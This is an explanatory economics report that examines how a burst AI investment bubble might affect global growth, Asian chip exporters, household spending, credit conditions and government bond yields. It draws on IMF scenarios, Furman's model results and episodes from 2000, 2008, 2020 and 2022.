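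Several economists doubt that bonds would provide much protection. Donovan himself expects US Treasuries to benefit less than usual, because American companies were at the centre of the boom. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, found that foreign investors withdrew money from the United States during the 2008 crisis. GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* explains that the flow into Treasuries came from traders unwinding investments they had funded by borrowing dollars. If fewer traders hold such positions in the next crisis, demand for Treasuries may be weaker.

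Capital Economics' *How would Treasuries fare if the AI bubble burst?* forecasts that the ten-year Treasury yield will barely change in 2027, when the firm assumes shares will slump. If that is right, governments would not get the relief of lower yields, but the United States would also avoid the rise in yields that the Committee fears.

### Why rising yields might come first

The main argument for the second view comes from the IMF's October 2026 report on financial stability. Vamvakidis and Wu, who summarised it, warn that a sharp rise in government bond yields could lower the value of other assets, including AI shares, by raising discount rates. The discount rate is the return investors require, and it tends to rise with bond yields because investors can always buy government bonds instead.

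The simple share model from earlier shows how strong the effect can be:

Price = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

A share that will pay 2 next year, with payouts growing by 5% a year, is worth 2/0.03, or about 67, at a discount rate of 8%. If bond yields rise by one percentage point and push the discount rate up to 9%, the share's value falls by a quarter to 2/0.04, or 50, even though the company's expected earnings have not changed.

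Slow-growing companies lose less of their value. If payouts grew by only 1% a year, the same rise in the discount rate would lower the price from about 28.6 to 25, a loss of one-eighth. At the original 8% discount rate, payouts in the first ten years make up about half of the slow-growing company's value but only about a quarter of the fast-growing one's.

A one-percentage-point rise is not an extreme assumption, because the average ten-year bond yield in the G7, a group of large advanced economies, rose by more than that between February and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Average G7 10-Year Bond Yield Rises More Than One Percentage Point* (2026).

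Higher yields can also hurt AI companies by raising the cost of replacing maturing loans, which is a serious problem for a borrower like CoreWeave. The IMF adds that higher yields lower the value of government bonds used as security for loans, so investors may have to sell other assets, such as AI shares. The Committee worries about the reverse, where losses on shares force funds to sell gilts.

The IMF's report treats an AI correction and a jump in yields as separate risks, either of which could come first. When an interviewer asked Wu which was most likely to cause the next crisis, he named a sharp rise in government bond yields as the greatest current concern, because so much of the financial system relies on those bonds. He thought a disorderly rise, in which sellers struggle to find buyers at reasonable prices, had become more likely than a year earlier. Trading in the largest government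 bond markets was still mostly orderly.

Some investors also see yields as the trigger. Mike Wilson, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, warned in May 2026 that continued turbulence in bonds could cause the first significant fall in shares since March, European Business Magazine reports. He still raised his twelve-month forecast for the S&P 500 at the same time.

Michael Hartnett of Bank of America cited three jumps in government bond yields that each marked the end of a boom: 2.3 percentage points in Japan in 1989, 2.6 points in the United States in 1999 and 1.5 points in China in 2007, according to *Break of this threshold could ’open the door to doom’ for markets*. These examples were chosen with hindsight, so they cannot show how often yields jump without a crash. Hartnett also treated 5% on the 30-year Treasury as a danger threshold. The yield was above that level in May 2026, yet the S&P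 500 went on to set new records until mid-August.

Share prices in the summer gave moderate support to the view that rising yields come first. Morris (2026), in *View from the markets*, compared returns from 29 June, when US yields reached a low, to late August. An index of American value shares, which are cheap relative to profits and less dependent on future growth, gained 5.2%. The Nasdaq 100 lost 1.9%, and technology shares in emerging markets lost 11.1%. This pattern fits the discount-rate argument, but technology shares had begun to fall earlier in June, before yields started to rise. Morris, a strategist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, thinks technology shares usually recover quickly from higher yields because their earnings grow faster.

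Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 crisis, offers the strongest objection. In his August article *Where Will the Global Bond Rout Hit Growth and Equities?*, he argues that the effect of higher yields depends on why they have risen. If they rise because of inflation or doubts about public debt, shares suffer. But if they rise because companies are borrowing to invest in productive technology, future growth rises too. In the example above, a discount rate of 9% and payout growth of 6% leave the price unchanged at about 67.

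In the first half of 2026, yields rose and semiconductor shares nearly doubled, so investors must have either expected profits to grow faster or accepted a smaller reward for the risk of owning shares. Good profits support the first explanation. The very low excess CAPE yield, the Bank of England's measure of the extra return on shares, suggests that the second also played a part, which would leave shares less protected against another rise in yields.

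AI companies' own borrowing may be helping to push yields up. Marc Seidner of the bond investor PIMCO said AI companies were issuing enough long-term debt to compete with governments for investors' money, though he did not think this was the main reason for higher yields. Wu attributed more than half of the rise since the start of the war to energy prices. So the AI boom may be raising the discount rate on its own profits, but probably not by enough to end the boom by itself.

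Whether bond yields rise or fall when shares fall helps to identify the cause. If higher yields are bringing shares down, yields rise as shares fall, as they did in the August sell-off. In October both fell. On 8 October, for example, both dropped after reports that OpenAI's revenue forecast was about $20 billion below what investors had expected, so bad news about AI was the more likely cause that day.

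Even a large rise in yields need not cause a crisis. In *The bond market isn't panicking*, Shearing (2026), the chief economist of Capital Economics, described the summer sell-off as investors asking for fair compensation in a riskier world. Shearing thought the danger would come if losses forced investors with borrowed money to sell into a falling market.

The remedy would depend on where the trouble began. Limits on borrowing by AI investors would do little to prevent a crash caused by inflation or public debt. To address that danger, the IMF recommends that governments rely less on short-term debt and adopt credible plans to reduce their deficits.

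### The four disputed questions

The Committee and its rivals disagree on four questions:

1. How much would global growth fall? Donovan and Rees expect a limited or temporary slowdown, while the Committee fears wider damage. Much depends on how far AI investment has been supporting growth and how sharply shareholders would cut their spending.
2. Would government bond yields rise or fall after a crash? Borges and Briggs expect them to fall. The Committee thinks worries about public debt could push them up. Someone who blames rising yields for the crash could agree with either side about what comes next.
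3. Would several risks strike at once? Donovan expects little contagion because the boom is concentrated in one industry. The Committee and the IMF point to debts and investment funds that connect that industry to the rest of the financial system.
4. Could the UK financial system absorb the losses? Most of the case for limited damage concerns American companies and the Federal Reserve. British banks and funds could face a harder test if gilt yields rose first, because their bonds would already have lost value when AI shares fell.

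## How much would global growth fall?

Published estimates of the loss to global growth range from a few tenths of a percentage point to more than one point. The lower figures are for a moderate fall in share prices and the higher ones for a collapse in AI investment, exports and share prices together, so much of the disagreement is about how severe the crash would be. The rest is about how much companies would cut data centre construction, how much shareholders would cut their spending, and how far lenders would charge other borrowers more or turn them away.

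### The IMF's scenarios

In October 2026 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. Its 2026 forecast was slightly higher than in July, largely because of AI investment. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports upgrades for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said AI investment was keeping global growth at around 3%, according to *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (Shalal and Wee, 2026).

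The IMF has twice estimated how much an AI correction would reduce global growth. In October 2025 its economists projected that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower growth by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) adds that the harm could be much greater if technology companies cut investment sharply, because moving workers and capital to other industries is costly.

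The October 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) contains a harsher scenario in which investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was.

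If the world would otherwise have grown by 3.4% in 2028, a loss of 1.3 points would leave growth of 2.1%. Population grows by a little under 1% a year, so average income would still rise. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF estimated the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced global growth in 2026 by about 0.3 points. The reduction would have been 0.9 points if other oil producers had not raised output and countries had not drawn on their stocks. At its worst, the AI scenario would reduce growth by more than four times as much as the closure did.

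The loss would add to a milder slowdown that the IMF already expects. Its main forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

AI investment grew between the two exercises. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects $800 billion or more in 2026. Cutting that spending by a quarter would have removed about $100 billion in 2025 and would remove about $200 billion in 2026. This may explain part of the jump from 0.4 to 1.3 points, though the IMF also assumed a much worse crash in the second exercise.

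### Cancelled data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Chips and other computing equipment account for $5.5 billion of that, and land, buildings and power for the other $2.7 billion. A company that has started construction may well finish the building and put off buying the chips, which cost the most and lose value fastest. Chip suppliers would then lose orders before American builders lost work.

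Most of those suppliers are outside the United States, which matters because of how economists calculate GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP counts only what a country produces, so imports have to be subtracted from total spending. If an American company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, US investment and US imports both rise by $100 and GDP does not change, so cancelling the order would not directly reduce US GDP.

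Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has used this point to argue that the boom has done surprisingly little for American output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy, a set of 284 equations called FRB/US, with and without the boom. He counted spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that companies import 75% of what they buy with it: about 90% of the computers and 80% of the communications equipment, but only 10% of the construction. The part that adds directly to US output is therefore small:

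1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

Furman's full simulation also gives about 0.3%, with unemployment lower by about 0.1 percentage points. In the model, construction workers' spending raises output further, but the Fed responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which lower output. The two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

The import share is the most important assumption. The direct effect would be 0.2% of GDP if companies imported 85% of the equipment and construction, and about 0.65% if they imported half. Furman thinks the true share may be higher than 75%.

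A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a much more dramatic figure, also from Furman. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. This figure overstates how much of that growth depended on AI. The category covers far more than data centres, and it includes imported equipment at full value because statisticians subtract imports in a separate line of the accounts. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more.

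Other investment has been weak. Excluding data centres and their equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22%. The AI boom may not have caused all of this. But once interest rates fell, companies could revive any projects they had shelved because rates were high, which would make up for some of the cancelled data centres.

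### Asian chip exporters

Imported equipment adds nothing to US GDP, but it does add to output in the countries that make it. By Furman's figures, data-centre spending is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP, so the extra imported equipment, at 1% of GDP, comes to about $340 billion a year. If American companies stopped buying it, most of the loss would fall on foreign exporters, although American chip designers such as Nvidia would also lose profits.

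Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole, so all of the extra spending counts towards world output. It equals 1.3% of US GDP, or about $440 billion, which is nearly 0.4% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. Cancelled data centres alone would therefore reduce world output by a slightly larger percentage than they would reduce US output.

South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier and Japan's were up by a fifth, 凤凰网 reports. These sales have masked weak consumer spending across much of Asia. They also depend on few buyers. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach. If American orders collapsed, the effect would depend heavily on whether Chinese companies kept buying. AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields*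 (2026) reports that the IMF named an AI correction among the region's growing risks.

Higher prices as well as larger volumes can raise the value of exports. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. In a crash this would go into reverse. If a chipmaker sold 20% fewer chips at prices 40% lower, its revenue would fall by 52%:

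0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Inflation-adjusted GDP follows the number of chips produced more closely than their price, so it would fall by much less than revenue. But profits, bonuses and tax receipts depend on revenue, so people in South Korea or Taiwan could feel much poorer than you would expect from the GDP figures.

Growth has also become more concentrated. According to the IMF, 32 economies now account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. Many of the strongest performers sell AI hardware and import little energy. A fall in AI hardware orders would not directly hurt poorer energy importers that sell none, but they are already paying more for fuel and have little protection if world demand weakens or foreign lenders withdraw.

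### Lower spending by shareholders

People tend to spend more when their wealth rises, even if they have not sold any shares, and to cut back when it falls. Economists call this the wealth effect and measure it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth gained or lost. If an American household's $400,000 in shares falls in value by a quarter, it loses $100,000. At 3 cents per dollar, it would then spend $3,000 less a year.

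The same calculation works for the whole country. If households lose $10 trillion:

$10 trillion × 0.03 = $300 billion

This is about 0.9% of US GDP. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the loss and the strength of the wealth effect.

| Fall in household wealth | 2 cents per dollar | 3 cents per dollar | 4 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | $80 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $120 billion (0.4%) | $160 billion (0.5%) |
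| $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $300 billion (0.9%) | $400 billion (1.2%) |
| $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.2%) | $600 billion (1.8%) | $800 billion (2.4%) |

The $10 trillion figure is plausible. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, gets the same loss in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* by supposing that American shares fall from 40 times profits to 30. He assumes that people cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, which he says is much less than for housing wealth. That would reduce spending by roughly 0.65% of American GDP. He thinks the real effect might be smaller, partly because prices could take more than a year to fall.

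The effect may be at the low end, partly because most shares belong to wealthy households, who can often absorb a loss without changing how they live. A brief fall also matters less than a lasting one. Share prices partly recovered after the Nasdaq's $4 trillion fall in November 2026, so households had little reason to cut their spending. Foreigners own many of the shares, so American households did not bear the whole loss.

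A one-off fall in spending of 0.9% of GDP would probably be spread over a year or two. If it took two years, it would subtract about 0.45 percentage points from growth in each year. Growth could then return to normal, although spending would stay lower than if shares had not fallen.

Much of what American households buy, such as restaurant meals and healthcare, comes from American businesses. A fall in household spending therefore reduces US output more, dollar for dollar, than a fall in orders for imported chips. In Furman's simulation, adding the stock market boom raises the gain in GDP from 0.3% to about 0.6%, and the reduction in unemployment from 0.1 to about 0.3 percentage points. He finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of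 the market rose by about half.

Savers in other countries would lose money too. A 40% fall in American AI shares would take about 10% off a fund that tracks the whole world market. A British worker with £50,000 in such a fund would lose £5,000 and, at 3 pence less spending per pound lost, spend £150 less a year. The cut may well be smaller because many British savers hold their shares in pensions they cannot touch for decades.

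### Dearer credit for other companies

A lender that loses money on AI debt has less to lend to others and may want a higher return for taking risks. A furniture maker could then pay more for a loan even though its business had not changed. Replacing £10 million of debt at an interest rate two percentage points higher would cost it an extra £200,000 a year, perhaps the wages of five or six employees. Companies with weak credit ratings and loans about to fall due would be in trouble first, because they cannot wait for markets to calm down.

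Private credit could make the shortage worse. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that direct-lending funds have promised many borrowers money on demand. A fund with £10 million in cash might have promised companies up to £30 million. In a normal year they might ask for £6 million, which the fund can cover. In a panic they might ask for £15 million, because each wants cash before credit becomes scarce. The fund would then have to raise another £5 million by borrowing or selling loans, and it would probably stop lending to new customers. A company that had no such promise would find it harder to borrow just when it needed the money.

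An American AI crash would probably slow UK growth most by making credit more expensive. In November 2026 the Bank of England judged British households and businesses resilient overall, but thought some would be less able to withstand further shocks because higher interest rates and costs were leaving some households with less money to spare. The Bank might also hesitate to cut interest rates quickly because, according to Xinhua, the IMF does not expect British core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until the end of 2027. A crash would lower inflation, but possibly not soon enough to help companies that had to refinance in the first few months.

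Other borrowers could also benefit from a crash. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, and the wider AI industry to borrow more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. If AI companies stopped issuing bonds, companies with strong credit ratings, such as a supermarket chain, might soon borrow more cheaply, even as weak companies struggled to borrow at all.

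### Adding up the losses

If American companies stopped all their extra data-centre spending and American households lost $10 trillion in wealth, the first two channels would together remove about $440 billion of investment and $300 billion of consumer spending, or about 0.6% of world output. This rough estimate leaves out higher borrowing costs and further spending cuts by people who lose their jobs, which would make the fall larger. It also leaves out any interest rate cuts and the recovery of other investment, which would make it smaller.

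The result lies between the IMF's two scenarios. The comparison is rough because the IMF's headline figure for global growth gives poorer countries more weight, and the United States less, than they have at market exchange rates. Still, it suggests that a loss of 1.3 percentage points in one year would require either a larger fall in share prices and investment or a serious credit squeeze.

Furman estimates much less damage. He says the model is basically symmetric, so if data-centre building and share prices gave up their gains, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, and a half-point loss would reduce that to 1.8%. Since the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, its slowdown would directly take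 little more than 0.1 points off global growth.

| Estimate | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and financial conditions tighten | 0.4 points of global growth |
| IMF, October 2026 | American investment, Asian exports and share prices all fall sharply | Up to 1.3 points of global growth in 2028 |
| Furman, November 2026 | The data-centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | About 0.5 points of US growth in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
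| Rees of Schroders, January 2026 | Technology companies abandon their investment plans | A mild US recession |

The gap between Furman and the IMF is smaller than it looks, because Furman's estimate covers only the United States, and his assumption about imports places most of the lost production in other countries. He also removes only the gains from the boom, whereas in a panic investors may push prices below where they started. His simulation includes no wave of defaults, and it assumes that people form expectations from past patterns in the data, which suits a gradual change better than a sudden loss of confidence. Furman calls the result the output of one model and "not the definitive truth".

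The size of the loss also depends on when the crash comes. Furman estimates that extra data-centre spending will have raised US GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if it levels off at 1.6% of GDP, and by about 0.7% if it keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year. With a larger gain to reverse, a crash could reduce GDP by more. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in data centres and related infrastructure to average about 3.6% of US GDP a year over 2025–2032, well above the current level, so a crash in 2028 could do considerably more harm than one in 2026.

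These figures exclude the growth that would be lost in later decades if AI failed to make workers more productive. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) projects that investment will provide most of AI's boost to growth in the near term and that productivity will matter more later. Carollo and other Federal Reserve economists found only small effects of AI on American productivity by mid-2026. A crash would therefore erase few existing productivity gains, but it could delay later ones by making new data centres harder to finance.

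In its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF warned that stronger competition might reduce the profits investors expect from AI, causing investment and share prices to fall even if productivity improved. Businesses that use AI would then pay less for it and keep more of the benefit. Growth would be weaker for a year or two, but the long-term gains could remain.

### After the dot-com crash

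The closest precedent is the crash that began in March 2000. Economists including Baker, in *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, compare the AI boom with the bubble of the late 1990s. The S&P 500 lost about half its value by October 2002. US growth fell from about 4% in 2000 to 1% in 2001, then rose to 1.7% in 2002. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, and output fell less than 1% from its peak.

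Global growth slowed from about 4.8% in 2000 to 2.5% in 2001, a bigger drop than in the IMF's AI scenario. Taiwan and Singapore, which relied on selling electronics, went into recession, while the UK avoided one. Based on the trade figures for 2026, one would expect roughly the same pattern in an AI crash.

The crash was only one cause of the slowdown. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate to 6.5% by May 2000, oil prices had risen, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted travel and business. Growth in 2000 had also been unusually fast, so some slowdown was likely anyway.

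American consumers increased their spending by about 2.5% a year after inflation in both 2001 and 2002, and the recession came mainly from companies cutting investment and running down inventories. This supports those who expect a limited slowdown, but rising house prices, tax cuts and lower interest rates all helped consumers then. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. In late 2026 it was considering rate rises, and governments had much more debt than in 2001.

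Data-centre spending is already a larger share of US GDP than telecoms and fibre-optic spending was during the late-1990s boom, according to Furman. American shares are also worth more relative to the economy than in 2000, so the same percentage fall would destroy more wealth. But American factories made a larger share of the country's computing equipment in 2000, so a similar cut in orders would now reduce production less in the United States and more in Asia.

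Many of the investors who paid for the networks lost their money in the crash, but American productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004 as companies learned to use computers and the internet.

### What data would settle the size

Better trade data would narrow the range most. If customs and company records showed that imports make up 90% of American firms' data-centre spending rather than 75%, the estimated direct effect on US GDP would drop from about 0.3% to 0.13%, and exporters would bear more of the loss. Gross exports overstate what each exporter stands to lose, because a server shipped from Mexico may contain memory from South Korea and processors from Taiwan. Economists need to know how much value each country adds. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* traces such links for technology exports from South Korea and Taiwan. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026),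 a Federal Reserve guide, covers the public data for assessing the effects in the United States.

South Korea publishes export figures at the start of each month and partial figures about every ten days, so they are among the earliest signs of falling orders. Hyperscalers update their spending plans only quarterly, but the updates show whether the companies are cancelling new sites or only delaying chip purchases.

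The wealth effect is harder to measure because shares and spending often rise together for other reasons, such as good news about jobs. Economists could compare households that own many shares with households on similar incomes that own few, before and after the fall in November 2026. If the first group cut its spending by 1 cent for each dollar lost, a $10 trillion fall would cost about 0.3% of US GDP. At 5 cents it would cost 1.5%, more than the gain Furman attributes to the boom.

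The most useful credit figures would be the interest rates that low-rated companies outside the AI industry pay and how much companies draw from lending funds during a scare. If those rates hardly moved when AI bonds fell, the largest loss estimates would look less likely. Construction figures could help show whether other investment would replace lost AI spending. If spending on factories and warehouses picked up after data-centre building slowed, that would support Furman's view that the boom had been holding back other projects.

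## Would government bond yields rise or fall?

If an AI crash slowed growth, investors would expect lower interest rates and look for safe assets, which would lower government bond yields. But governments would also collect less tax and borrow more, which could raise yields. Past crashes and the markets of autumn 2026 suggest that the ten-year US yield would probably fall, though by less than it did after 2000 or in 2008. A lasting rise is more likely in a country such as France, where investors already doubt the public finances. Yields almost anywhere could jump for a few days if leveraged funds had to sell bonds.

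### Forces that would lower yields

The central bank's response usually matters most. Suppose investors expect short-term interest rates to average 4% over the next ten years. A crash then persuades them that the central bank will cut to 2%, stay there for three years and go back to 4%. The average they expect becomes:

(3 × 2% + 7 × 4%) / 10 = 3.4%

If the term premium stays the same, the three years of low rates reduce the ten-year yield by 0.6 percentage points, but the thirty-year yield by only 0.2, because they are averaged over a longer period. If worries about public debt also add 0.4 points to the term premium on both bonds, the ten-year yield falls by 0.2 points and the thirty-year yield rises by 0.2. Borges, who expects yields to fall, could therefore be right about ten-year bonds, while the rise the Committee fears could occur in thirty-year bonds.

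Demand for safety would help some governments more than others. A fund manager in the euro area who wants less risk may sell French bonds and buy German ones, which raises yields in France and lowers them in Germany.

The end of AI borrowing would leave more money for governments to borrow, as Briggs argued, but they might need most of it. By early September 2026, AI-related companies had been borrowing at a rate of roughly $650 billion a year. Advanced economies together produce about $70 trillion a year, so if a slowdown widened their deficits by 1% of GDP, they would borrow an extra $700 billion. Technology companies would also stop spending their own cash on data centres, and some of it would probably end up in government bonds or bank deposits. Total demand for capital would therefore still fall, but by less than AI investment fell.

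### How slower growth raises the debt ratio

A simpler, approximate version of the debt formula used earlier separates the effects of interest, growth and the budget:

Change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary balance

The interest rate here is the average rate the government pays on all its debt. The primary balance is the primary deficit with its sign reversed, so a surplus is positive.

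Take a government with debt of 100% of GDP, an average interest rate of 4%, growth of 4% and a primary balance of zero. Its debt ratio doesn't change. If growth drops by one point to 3%, the ratio rises by one point a year:

(4% − 3%) × 100% − 0 = 1% of GDP

To stop the rise, the government would need to raise taxes or cut spending by 1% of GDP, which in the UK is about £30 billion a year. If debt were 50% of GDP, it would need half as much.

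The primary balance would also get worse. If taxes bring in 40% of GDP and output is 1% lower than planned, revenue falls by about 0.4% of the original GDP, while the government's bill for pensions and salaries stays the same. Lower GDP and lower revenue together raise the debt ratio by about 1.4 points in the first year. If growth then returns to 4% but the economy never makes up the lost output, the budget gap remains and the ratio keeps rising by 0.4 points a year. If growth stays at 3% for five years, the gap widens every year and the ratio rises by about 11 points in total.

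Tax revenue could fall further after a crash in share prices because investors would pay less tax on their gains and technology workers would earn smaller bonuses. Lower inflation would also hurt the public finances because it slows the economy's growth in cash terms, while most government debt is fixed in cash terms.

The debt path in this calculation would not necessarily raise yields, because lenders might not be worried by it. Japan has had a debt ratio above 200% for years and paid very little to borrow for most of that time.

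### Why higher yields reach the interest bill slowly

The faster a government has to replace its debt, the sooner higher yields raise its interest bill. Suppose a tenth of its debt matures each year and yields rise from 4% to 5%. With debt at 100% of GDP, the annual interest bill rises by about 0.1% of GDP after one year, 0.5% after five and the full 1% after ten. If a fifth of the debt matures each year, the full effect arrives in five years. New borrowing to cover a deficit adds a little more.

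In the first year, a one-point fall in growth raises the debt ratio about ten times as much as a one-point rise in yields. If yields fall in a crash, a government saves little on interest at first, but it starts losing tax revenue immediately.

How long a government is protected from higher yields depends on when its debt matures. The average US Treasury bond or bill has about six years left to run, and around a third of the debt matures within a year. The average gilt has more than twice as long left, which protects the British government better, but two parts of its interest bill can change faster. About a quarter of gilts are index-linked, so the amount the government owes on them rises with inflation. The Bank of England also paid for the gilts it still holds by creating deposits for commercial banks, on which it pays Bank Rate. A cut in Bank Rate after a crash would immediately save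 the public sector money on those deposits.

Governments have been giving up some of this protection by issuing more short-term debt, as the Bank of England noted in July. Such debt is cheaper when long yields are high, but governments have to refinance it sooner, so they are exposed sooner if lenders lose confidence.

### Forced selling by leveraged funds

Bond yields can also jump because the owners of the bonds run short of cash. Take again a fund with assets of 20 times its capital, this time £100 million of gilts and £5 million of its own money. If gilt prices fall by 2%, the fund loses £2 million, or 40% of its capital:

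2% × 20 = 40%

A ten-year bond loses that much when its yield rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The fund now has £98 million of gilts and £3 million of capital, so its leverage is nearly 33. To get back to 20, it must sell £38 million of gilts, well over a third of its holdings. A 5% fall in prices would wipe out its capital.

A fund can also be forced to sell gilts when their prices haven't moved. If it loses £1 million on AI shares and wants to keep its leverage at 20, it has to sell £20 million of gilts. Losses on shares could therefore raise UK government borrowing costs even on a day when most investors want safe assets.

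Most hedge funds with this much leverage protect themselves against a general fall in bond prices. In the basis trade, a fund buys government bonds and sells futures, which are promises to deliver such bonds later at a price fixed today. It profits from a small gap between the two prices. If bonds and futures both fall by 2%, the fund gains on the futures what it loses on the bonds. But if bonds fall by 2.5% and futures by 2%, its net loss is 0.5% of the value of its bonds, which at 20 times leverage is 10% of its capital. When many funds sell bonds at once, bonds fall further than futures, and every fund with the same trade loses money.

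Hedge funds now do more than half of the trading in European government bonds, up from 30% in 2020, according to European Central Bank estimates in Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny*. In the UK, they account for £85 billion of the £200 billion of net borrowing in the gilt repo market. HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026) reports that they held a record 7% of US Treasuries at the end of 2025, and quotes Sarah Breeden describing the new owners of government debt as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international". Insurers and pension funds, which used to own more of this debt, could usually wait for prices to recover.

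The Bank of England thinks a spiral of forced sales would be most likely if funds could no longer renew their loans at a price they could afford, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

Leverage can push yields down as well. A fund that has bet on falling bond prices loses money when investors rush into bonds, and it has to buy bonds to close the bet. So leverage tends to enlarge whichever move in yields comes first. It would turn a fall in yields into a rise only if funds lost heavily on something else or lost their funding.

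### Five earlier shocks

Ten-year yields fell in the two long bear markets of the 2000s but rose sharply, for at least a few days, in the three more recent episodes.

| Episode | Shares | Ten-year government bond yield | Main cause of the move in yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 to October 2002 | S&P 500 down 49% | US: from about 6.2% to 3.6% | Recession, low inflation and large Federal Reserve rate cuts |
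| 2008 | S&P 500 down 38% | US: from about 4.0% to 2.2% | Bank failures, rate cuts almost to zero and demand for safety |
| March 2020 | S&P 500 down 34% in under five weeks | US: down to 0.5%, up to 1.2% within nine days, then down again | Fear of recession, then a rush for cash |
| September 2022 | FTSE 100 down about 2% in three trading days | UK: from about 3.5% to 4.5% in the same three days | Unfunded tax cuts, then forced sales by pension investors |
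| April 2025 | S&P 500 down 12% in four trading days | US: from about 4.2% to 4.0%, then up to 4.5% | Tariffs, which threatened both growth and inflation, and sales by leveraged funds |

The dot-com crash supports those who expect yields to fall. The US government's budget went from a surplus of 2.3% of GDP in 2000 to a deficit of 1.5% in 2002, as tax revenue collapsed and Congress cut taxes. The deficit hardly worried investors, because federal debt was only about a third of GDP. Federal debt is now around 100% of GDP, and the Fed has less room to cut rates than it did then.

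In 2008 American public finances got much worse, but government bond yields fell. Private borrowers were defaulting, so lenders accepted low returns from a government that could create the currency it owed. This is probably the best evidence that rising debt doesn't have to raise yields in a crisis.

In March 2020 yields at first fell, as most investors expected, and reached record lows. Then companies, investment funds and foreign central banks all wanted dollars at once, and they sold Treasuries because those were easiest to sell. Hedge funds with basis trades lost money as bonds fell relative to futures, and they sold too. The ten-year yield more than doubled in nine days while shares were still falling. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month, and yields came down again.

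The UK had a worse version in 2022. On 23 September the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the falling prices hurt liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Pension schemes use these funds to hold more long-term gilts than they could afford outright, so that their assets rise and fall with the pensions they owe. The thirty-year yield rose by more than a percentage point in under a week, cutting the price of long gilts by roughly a fifth. A fund with assets three times its capital would have lost about 60% of that capital. Lenders asked for more security, the funds sold gilts to raise cash, and the sales lowered prices again. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by offering to buy long gilts, and spent £19.3 billion.

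After the Middle East war began in 2026, hedge funds cut their gilt repo borrowing by almost the same amount, £19 billion, and the market stayed orderly. The 2022 sales were harder to absorb because they came within days and fell mostly on long and index-linked gilts, which few investors other than pension funds want. Members of the Committee also think the market is more stable than it was in 2022, partly because regulators have made LDI funds hold more cash and security, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*.

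The 2022 crisis is weak evidence about an AI crash because shares barely fell and the shock came from the government itself. But it shows how much doubts about fiscal policy, together with leverage, can raise yields. They added a full point to ten-year yields in three days. In the earlier example, interest rates had to be two points lower for three years to reduce the ten-year yield by 0.6 points.

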